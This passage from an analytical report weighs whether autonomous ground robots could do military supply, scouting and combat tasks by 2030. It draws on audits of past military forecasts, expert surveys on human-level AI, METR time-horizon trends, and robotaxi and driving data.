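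Both doubts are now outdated as far as AI's underlying abilities are concerned. Chatbots hold long, fluent conversations on almost any subject, and AI systems have proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. But these abilities may not be enough for the military jobs. Villagers may not want to confide in an armed robot, however well it talks. A plan to deceive an enemy general can't be checked line by line like a mathematical proof, and its real test comes only when somebody tries it. Morton could therefore still be right that people will do this work in 2030, but for different reasons.

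Morton seems to have got the order of progress largely backwards. He forecast that in 2030 more machines than soldiers would move around the battlefield, while people would still do the talking and creative planning. In 2026, software that can talk and plan is widespread, but vehicles that drive themselves across rough ground are mostly still in trials. It was possible to foresee this. Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Morton used, had pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to give a computer an adult's reasoning than a one-year-old's perception and movement.

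Computing power turned out not to be the main obstacle. Morton expected a processor to reach the estimated 100 trillion instructions a second in 2030. The best AI chips passed that around 2020, if each simple arithmetic operation counts as an instruction. A likelier obstacle is the shortage of training examples. Developers could train language models on vast amounts of existing text, but nobody had a comparable record of vehicles crossing ditches. Mistakes in training are also more serious for vehicles, because one can wreck the vehicle, while a bad sentence does almost no harm.

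Impressive chatbots are therefore weak evidence that ground robots are nearly ready for the three military tasks. Software can now write a scout robot's report clearly and work out where it should look next, but the robot still has to reach the wood without falling into a hole and recognise a gun under a net. Fluent language helps even less with the supply task, because most of the difficulty is in the driving.

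### The record of military forecasts

One thesis could have been unlucky in its timing. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked a larger set of forecasts over a similar horizon. Kott, who had also listed what AI would need on the battlefield, was then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director.

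Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that predicted military technology in 2020, and kept five that were detailed enough to check. These were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study group, and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, and anything too vague or too secret to assess. After merging duplicates, they had 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

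Ten senior scientists then judged whether each statement had come true. They worked separately and could skip subjects outside their expertise, so each statement got between four and ten ratings, 637 in total. Ratings ran from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit in between. Where the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view rather than a simple average, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

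The main standard for counting a statement as entirely true was that the system had reached technology readiness level 8, meaning it was finished and tested. Kott and Perconti deliberately did not require level 9, which means success on real missions, because that depends on whether there is a war. A statement also counted as entirely true if the system was on sale commercially, or if any technologically developed country had it in operational use, even as an experiment. These alternatives are much looser, because a company can sell a robot that doesn't work very well, and an army can experiment with one that it later rejects.

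The average score across the 81 statements was 0.76. If a score of at least half counts as a success, 66 statements (81%) succeeded. Kott and Perconti also reported that 89% of the statements had pointed to a promising line of research, but this is little evidence of accurate timing, since a technology can remain promising for decades.

Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical things. The 38 statements on sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large in their success rates would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries, or about once in 29 if a score of exactly half counts as a failure. Kott and Perconti report that Albright (2002) found the same pattern in forecasts from 1967 about the year 2000.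 About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to computing already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

Part of the gap in the military forecasts comes from how Kott and Perconti put the list together. Direct-fire weapons had the lowest average of any category, at 0.50. Its nine statements include one that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms and another that an aircraft's laser will be able to destroy other aircraft. Two others, about electromagnetic guns, conflict in a similar way. At most one statement in each pair can be true, so the category could not have scored much above 0.78 even if every other forecast had been perfect.

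An autonomous ground vehicle belongs to both groups, since it has to process information and cross a field. Kott and Perconti published the individual ratings for the two directly relevant statements. Seven of nine experts gave a full 1 to "A robotic (unmanned?) ground vehicle will be used as a scout", for an average of 0.89. For the statement that a tank, gun or mortar "will operate unmanned", six of eight gave a 1 and one gave a 0, for an average of 0.84.

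Both statements scored highly, but neither requires autonomy. A small robot with a camera and a soldier at the controls would satisfy the first. The second had arguably come true before any of the forecasters wrote. Morton mentions the Soviet Teletank, a radio-controlled light tank with machine guns and a flamethrower, which the Soviet army used in its war against Finland in 1939–40. It had no camera, so its operator had to keep it in sight, and it probably wasn't much use, but it would still have met the test of operational use somewhere in the world. The scores are therefore evidence that uncrewed scouts and guns existed, but they are almost no help in judging whether such machines could work under jamming.

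### Why Fye's figure is so much lower

Fye and colleagues (2013) found that technology forecasts in general did much worse. According to Kott and Perconti, the study found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts were.

Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful if the error in its date was no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that allows an error of about seven years in either direction. If the technology appeared in 2008, the forecast would fail under this rule because the technology came too early, but Kott and Perconti would count it as entirely true. If the technology appeared in 2025, the forecast would succeed under Fye's rule and fail under theirs. The low score under Fye's rule may mean that forecasters are bad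 at predicting dates even when they are good at predicting what will eventually exist.

Partial credit explains little of the gap, since 71 of the 81 military statements scored 0 or 1. The 14% also doesn't cover the horizon that Kott and Perconti studied, because Fye's team dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

The figure of 0.76 may be too high. All ten assessors were civilian employees of the US Army in senior technical jobs. They knew the subject but were judging fields in which they had built their careers. Kott and Perconti also used the result to argue that long-term forecasts can guide research spending of the kind their own laboratory does. None of this implies bad faith, but assessors from outside the Army might have been stricter, particularly where a vague statement left room for interpretation.

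Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. They changed statements that a technology might be available by 2020, given enough progress in some area of research, to plain statements that it would be available. This could help or hurt a forecaster, because a cautious guess earned the same credit as a confident prediction if it came true and the same zero if it failed. Removing the caveats also made it impossible to check whether the forecasters had been cautious about the right things. O'Hanlon, who supplied more statements than anyone else, had discussed his uncertainties at length.

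Another problem is that nearly all the statements predict that something will exist. Without a matching set of technologies that the forecasters considered and rejected, a high score can reflect easy predictions as much as good judgement. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not measure how often forecasters failed to foresee something that did appear, and they consider such failures just as serious.

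The rule used to judge a forecast like Morton's greatly affects the result. Under the rule in Kott and Perconti, "robots will carry supplies on their own" would be entirely true if a single army were trying out a few self-driving supply carriers in 2030. That rule does not depend on the number of machines, so it cannot test the claim that machines will outnumber soldiers. Fye's rule could test it, but it allows a 21-year forecast a margin of more than six years, so Morton's forecast would still count as correct if machines first outnumbered soldiers in early 2036.

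## Surveys of when AI will match humans

Morton took his dates for human-surpassing AI from a web page of collected guesses. Researchers have since surveyed thousands of AI specialists, including many who would never have published a guess. In the largest survey, from 2023, the combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Defence papers about future wars now cite dates like this. They are better evidence than Morton had, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded, and most are only loosely related to battlefield tasks such as driving ammunition across a field.

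### How a survey produces a date

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led three nearly identical surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016. Her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two, from 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the team invited researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, offering $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to reduce the chance that people with strong views about AI's future would be more likely to take part.

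The main question concerns human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the questionnaires call "high-level machine intelligence". It arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so they estimated when machines would have this capability, even if only in a laboratory.

Half the respondents estimated how many years would pass before the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability question). The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years question). Each person therefore supplied three points linking a number of years to a probability.

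The researchers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for any year. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its density at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape and *θ* sets how many years it spreads over. They average everyone's curves year by year, and the survey's 50% date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

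Averaging gives a minority who expect AI soon a lot of influence over the early years of the forecast. If one person in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2027 and everyone else gives that no chance, the averaged curve stands at 10% in 2027, the same as if everyone had answered 10%. The effect can be large. In the 2016 results on automating all jobs, the averaged curve reached 10% after 20 years, but the median respondent put a 10% chance at 50 years.

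### The effect of wording

In 2023, people who answered the fixed-probability version of the question put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who answered the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. The dates should match, because both versions ask for the same probability curve. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace's team gives them equal weight.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes a much bigger difference. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date for all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

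The group's answers are inconsistent because they put the date for all jobs later than the date for all tasks. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Before the question about all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

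In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested another possibility that the published discussion omits: people may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. If so, the 2047 date is largely a forecast about software, and planners can learn little from it about ground robots. But the written answers give this idea little support. When people named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56, and some of those jobs require manual skill.

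The researchers also estimated the timing indirectly, by asking people how far their own branch of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it and extending that rate in a straight line. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all jobs. This is a modest reason to take the earlier date more seriously.

### The results since 2012

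Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of this kind in 2012 and 2013. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) lists the groups they approached, including the 100 most cited authors in AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Of the 170 people who replied, only 29 came from the most-cited list, while 72 came from an AGI conference.

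Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, thought an earlier survey's result was skewed because it included people who try to build general intelligence, who probably expect it sooner. This group also had the highest response rate, 64% compared with 31% overall. Walsh therefore separately surveyed AI researchers, robotics researchers, and non-experts who found the survey through an online article about a poker-playing program. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers again, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

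| Asked in | Survey | Who answered | Responses | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | People working in AI | 170 | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | 352 | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh | Robotics experts | 101 | 2065 |
| 2017 | Walsh | AI experts | 200 | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh | Readers of a news site | 548 | 2039 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | 524 | 2060 |
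| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | 2,778 | 2047 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Müller and Bostrom, and later Walsh, used an easier definition, which requires only that a computer can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. They also reported the median answer rather than an averaged curve. In Grace's surveys, only some respondents saw the HLMI question: 259 in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023.

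Walsh's robotics experts are the group closest to the subject of battlefield machines, and they gave almost the same answer as the AI experts. The four-year difference between the two medians probably means nothing, because Walsh's short list of answer choices jumped from 2050 to 2075 and both medians are interpolated between those years. For a 10% chance, the robotics experts gave the earlier date, 2033 against 2035. They were therefore no more pessimistic about AI in general, but Walsh didn't ask them about specific battlefield skills such as crossing a ditch.

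Respondents' forecasts varied more with where they had studied than with whether they worked on robots. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. By 2023, the Asian group expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

The forecast date for AI to match humans at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier over the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over those same months, the average 50% date for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys became only one year earlier. It is odd that the overall date moved so much more than the dates for individual tasks, and some of the shift may reflect a change in respondents' mood.

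### Panels and forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests).

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as an AI system on sale that can outperform a strong professional (the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the tasks in every "primarily non-physical occupation", at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens,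 the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which puts the experts' unconditional 50% date in the late 2050s. That is later than the earlier survey's 2047, even though AI improved a lot between the two surveys and this definition leaves out physical work. The gap may exist because the surveys asked different people, and because the panel is predicting when a majority will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it does.

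Questions about other people's future opinions are also easy to misreport. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic, titotal, found an error in how the institute's first report presented such a question, and the institute revised the report.

Other evidence from the same panel suggests that expectations are rising. On Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8, the superforecasters' average rating for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 as of 2023 to 2031 as of 2025.

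### What the 2023 survey implies for 2030

None of the headline dates is 2030, but the published figures are enough to estimate the chance for that year. Counting from 2023, the averaged curve for all tasks reached 10% after 4 years (2027) and 50% after 24 years (2047). The gamma curve through both points has *k* ≈ 1.07 and *θ* ≈ 31.5 years, and gives about 17% at 7 years (2030). A straight line between the points gives 16%, so the estimate depends little on the exact shape of the curve.

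For all occupations, the points are 10% after 14 years and 50% after 93 years. Here *k* is almost exactly 1, so the chance within *t* years simplifies to 1 − 2^(−*t*/93), which is about 5% for *t* = 7.

These figures are approximate because an average of many gamma curves is not a gamma curve. The wording of the question affects the estimates more than the curve fitting does. If the curves behind the two versions of the HLMI question had roughly the same simple shape, people who gave years implied about a 25% chance of HLMI by 2030, and people who gave probabilities implied about 13%. The same survey can therefore support estimates from 5% to 25%, depending on which respondents a reader picks.

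Three of the seven years have also passed. The fitted curve gave HLMI roughly an 8% chance of arriving by late 2026, and it hasn't arrived. If nothing else had changed, the chance of HLMI by 2030 would now be about 10%. But much else has changed, and most respondents would probably give a higher figure today.

### Trucks, races and laundry

Grace's surveys also cover specific tasks and occupations, a few of which are much closer to land autonomy than HLMI is. A task is "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) published, respondents had to say when the occupation of truck driver would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people.

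| Item | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as a truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | Some trucks run with nobody aboard on chosen routes; the whole job is not automated |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | Early 2028 | By 2033 | Rapid progress; could be met on time |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | About 2022 | By 2033 | At least a year late by 2023; demonstrations since |
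| Building any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | By 2033 | Apparently missed |
| Wiring a new house | Not asked | 2040 | Not met |

The truck forecast is the most informative. In 2016, respondents expected an automated truck driver in 11 years. In 2023 they expected one in about 12 years, since Grace and colleagues rank it between two tasks that were both 12 years off. The expected wait had not shrunk after seven years of progress in AI, even though truck driving is the item with the most money behind it. A supply robot would have an easier job in some ways, since it could go slowly and avoid civilian traffic, but it would have no road to follow.

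Forecasts for most of these items changed little after ChatGPT's release. Among people who gave years, the average wait for HLMI fell by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023, but the averages for truck driving, laundry and LEGO changed by less than a year. Only the average for the street race changed much, by about three and a half years.

That shift was reasonable. In April 2025 the winning robot in a Beijing half-marathon took about two hours and 40 minutes, more than twice as long as the fastest man, and had people on hand to help it. Running robots improved very quickly after that. But a race on a marked, paved course tests legs, balance and batteries, so it is poor evidence of whether a robot can choose its own way through a wood while carrying a load.

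Researchers surveyed in 2016 badly misjudged the order in which AI would master some tasks. They expected robots to fold laundry in 5.6 years and AI to write a good school history essay in 9.6 years. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Asterisk's 2023 review of the survey, reports that AI started writing such essays in 2022, well ahead of schedule, while laundry folding was still unsolved. Companies have since filmed robots folding clothes, but selected clips don't show that a robot can match a shop employee's speed all day. The review calls the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall, which is fair on average, though AI mastered some tasks earlier than forecast and others later.

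AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in physical work. In 2023 researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. They thought a robot would probably be able to wire a house by 2040. AI has since proved results that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, but no robot has yet wired a house unaided.

### Forecasters who expected too little

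If the dates forecast in academic surveys are too late, one cause may be who responds. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents to Grace's 2023 survey as among non-respondents. Industry researchers see unreleased systems, so having too few of them may make a survey's forecasts later. But they may also have more reason to talk up their products.

Over shorter periods, forecasters have sometimes done well, and in 2025 the typical forecaster was close to right or somewhat too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the corrected result was 72.6%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of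 hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

On April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model. In under three weeks, AI had made most of the progress the median expert expected by the end of the year. The institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with the same reliability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

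The record of underestimating AI comes almost entirely from digital tasks such as mathematics, hacking and software, so it would be a mistake, or at least premature, to move forecasts for ground robots earlier because of it. The checkable forecasts from 2016 about physical tasks mostly erred in the other direction. Laundry folding and LEGO assembly were late, and the expected date for truck driving moved later. However, the sample is tiny, and robotics may be about to speed up.

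### From human-level AI to the battlefield

The supply task doesn't require HLMI. Armies relied on mules for centuries, and a mule can't do any of the jobs in the surveys, but it can cross bad ground in poor light without falling into holes. A carrier needs that ability, some navigation and a way of staying out of sight, but not the skills of an electrician or a surgeon. Machines could therefore master the supply task decades before HLMI, so a low chance of HLMI by 2030 is very weak evidence that they won't do so by then.

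Read literally, HLMI would be sufficient for all three tasks, because "every task" includes driving supplies through mud, watching a tree line and clearing a trench. The 5% to 17% chance of HLMI by 2030 from the 2023 survey is therefore a lower bound on the chance that machines will be able to do these things by then. The bound is unreliable, because the respondents were thinking about human workers and probably not about infantry. It is also far too low to be useful for the supply task. It is most relevant to the combat task, which no narrower survey item closely resembles, but even there it concerns only what machines could do.

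The institute's 2026 survey defines AGI differently, covering only non-physical work. A system could meet that definition and still be no help to a carrier stuck in a stream. Better software can't detect a ditch that the sensors miss, and better reasoning would not have stopped AlphaTruck's processor from overheating. The strongest models run in data centres, which a vehicle can't reach when its communications are jammed, and an onboard computer has to share a battery with the motors.

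Software this capable would still help indirectly. It could write driving code, find faults in test data and design better sensors, which might considerably shorten the wait for good ground robots. People would then have to build the hardware and test it on real ground, which takes months even when the design is right. If AGI for office work arrived in 2029, few of these improvements would reach ordinary units by the end of 2030.

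The item in Grace's surveys closest to the scouting task is recognising a new object in varied settings after seeing one labelled picture of it, such as spotting a platypus in nature photos after seeing only one before. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do this by about the end of 2025. The item is a fair test of learning from few examples, which Kott and Stump wanted from battlefield machines. A gun crew with a camouflage net and a dummy gun is harder to spot than a platypus, because the crew will change its methods once it learns what the software looks for.

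### A defence paper and its 2040 date

Defence writers use these surveys. Keith Dear's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (2024), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank for technology and national security, discusses war between 2035 and 2050. Dear runs an AI company, and the paper gives his own views, not the think tank's. He expects machines to lead all decisions in this period, including those about warfare, and uncrewed systems to have replaced crewed ones long before 2050.

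Dear relies mainly on crowd forecasts from Metaculus. He reports that they predict "weak AGI", at the 75th percentile of human ability, in 2027. They predict superintelligence, which would beat people at all tasks, including those that need dexterity and movement, in 2032. He adds that AI experts broadly agree, citing Grace's 2023 survey as giving a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, "down thirteen years from 2060".

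The correct date is 2047, which is thirteen years before 2060 and matches the page Dear cites, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The error matters because Dear places high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the first five years of his period, when 2047 is near the end of it.

Dear also treats HLMI as another name for weak AGI, but it is much closer to what he calls superintelligence. HLMI has to beat human workers at every task and cost less, whereas a weak AGI only has to match a fairly able person. The comparable forecasts are 2032 from the crowd and 2047 from the experts, so the survey he offers as support gives a date 15 years later than his main source does.

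Dear may still be right. Progress in software since 2024 has been closer to the crowd's expectations than to the researchers'. But his argument needs machines that can move and fight as well as think, and the survey offers less support for those than he supposed. The AI Impacts page also gives a date of 2116 for automating all occupations, presumably including soldiers, which is 66 years after his period ends.

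## Measured trends in software, road driving and robots

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend instead of relying on expert opinion. They work out how fast a quantity has been growing and assume that it will keep growing at that rate. Morton had no such measurements in 2009, but years of them now exist for software agents and driverless cars. The method goes wrong if the growth rate changes or if the quantity has little to do with the job being forecast. The second problem is the bigger worry for ground robots, because AI's best-measured trend concerns software.

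### How METR builds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

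P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* · log₂(*t*/*h*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average *β* of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

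The same curve gives horizons for higher reliability. With *β* at 0.6, the task length a model completes 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which agrees with what Kwa, West and colleagues measured. The 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, but this is an extrapolation, because measuring it directly would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A commander would probably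 prefer this to random failure, since a unit can learn which jobs a machine always fails.

From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) got a similar figure, 196 days, when it recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks for the newer models. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

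### Extending the trend to 2030

The 38 months from November 2026 to January 2030 allow about 10.6 doublings. That would multiply 27 hours by roughly 1,500, to about 40,000 hours, or some 20 years of work for one person. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the result would be about 1,200 hours, or seven months of work. The two growth rates therefore give results that differ about 35-fold, though even the lower figure would be far beyond today's models.

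Extending the trend has worked fairly well over one year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of 2026, made when the record was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, which the forecaster raised to 24 in case growth was speeding up. Then a new model reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after the previous record-holder, and the forecaster decided that 24 had been too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Extending a trend for three years is much riskier, because a small error in the doubling time compounds.

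Even if the trend holds, a model with a 40,000-hour horizon would fail at half of tasks of that length. On METR's curve, its horizon at 99% reliability would be about 200 hours. That would be very impressive for a programmer, but METR's tasks are computer work, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result.

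Models do less well when a task is messy or needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. But METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

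Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with data on how AI performs at real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, Naam's projection gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research tasks, which works out at about 12 minutes. Part of that gap comes from the projection, since METR's latest measurement, converted to 80% reliability with the curve above, is between five and six hours. That is still about 27 times OpenAI's figure, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks can be a poor guide to untidy ones even when both involve software.

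Battlefield tasks have complications that neither set of data covers. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, but a supply vehicle that misjudges a stream bank may not get a second attempt. Objects on a battlefield also move, as when a gun crew moves its gun, while the files a programming agent works on stay in place.

### How much slower driving has been

METR's 2025 comparison of domains used existing test results, including those for one real driving system. Time horizons for programming, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers a car while a person watches, was doubling about every 20 months.

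The driving data came from a website that collects owners' reports of how far their cars go between disengagements, the moments when a driver has to take over. METR converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that averages ten hours between disengagements would have a horizon of just under seven hours. The ammunition example also assumed a constant rate.

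Long drives and long programming tasks are hard for different reasons. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are one short task repeated. A ten-hour drive is closer to that than to ten hours of debugging, where each fix reveals something new. A model that can plan a year of engineering work may therefore have no particular advantage at driving for an hour without a mistake. Rare failures matter more in driving, and they are hard to train away because they seldom appear in the data.

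If the distance that driving systems cover between interventions doubles every 20 months, it would double 1.9 times between November 2026 and January 2030, growing a little under fourfold, while software horizons would grow 1,500-fold. The driving estimate is rough because Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they trust it, and the data stop in mid-2025. The data also exclude Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which METR thought was probably far ahead of Tesla, because Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR needed.

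Computer use is a more hopeful precedent for robots. When METR made its comparison, AI agents using a screen and mouse had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming or reasoning. On the OSWorld test, an early analysis traced more than 75% of sampled failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Like many robots, the agents planned reasonably well but missed what they were aiming at. People had scored about 72% on the same test, and by Epoch AI's corrected figure, the best AI had matched them by the end of 2025. So a domain that lags badly can catch up quickly. However, a missed click does almost no harm, and developers can run thousands of virtual computers at once.

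### Robotaxis as evidence from structured roads

Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By September 2026 the service covered 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates by city, listed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest fleets, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco.

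Waymo's cars had driven about 437 million km without a human driver through June 2026, according to the mileages the company publishes for its five main areas. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, than it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

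There were 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Chance alone could easily have made the actual count one or eight, but even eight would be a reduction of about 86%. The airbag comparison is based on far more events, with roughly 435 expected and 78 actual.

In an earlier paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers analyzed the first 91 million km by type of crash. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Peer review adds some confidence in the method, but the company chose the roads its cars would use.

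For a supply unit, how often a self-driving vehicle needs help is a better measure than its safety record, because a vehicle that stops whenever it is unsure can have an excellent crash record and still deliver nothing. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives figures that Waymo filed with California's regulator for July to September 2026. The cars drove 53.6 million km in the state and made 161,824 stops at which remote staff assisted them, or one every 331 km on average.

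If those stops came at random, about 97% of 10 km trips would need no help. That is better than the 95% in the ammunition example, so a robotaxi whose link failed could finish most short trips on its usual streets. The true figure might be higher, because a car may request help with a problem it could have resolved alone in a few more minutes, or lower, because cars also get stuck in ways that remote staff can't fix.

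On a battlefield, without maps or lanes, the figure would be much worse. Waymo also decides where and when its cars run. In 2026 it stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, then resumed gradually. An army can't suspend operations on difficult ground for two months while engineers improve the software. Vehicles that run identical software also share its faults, so an enemy who finds one can use it against the whole fleet.

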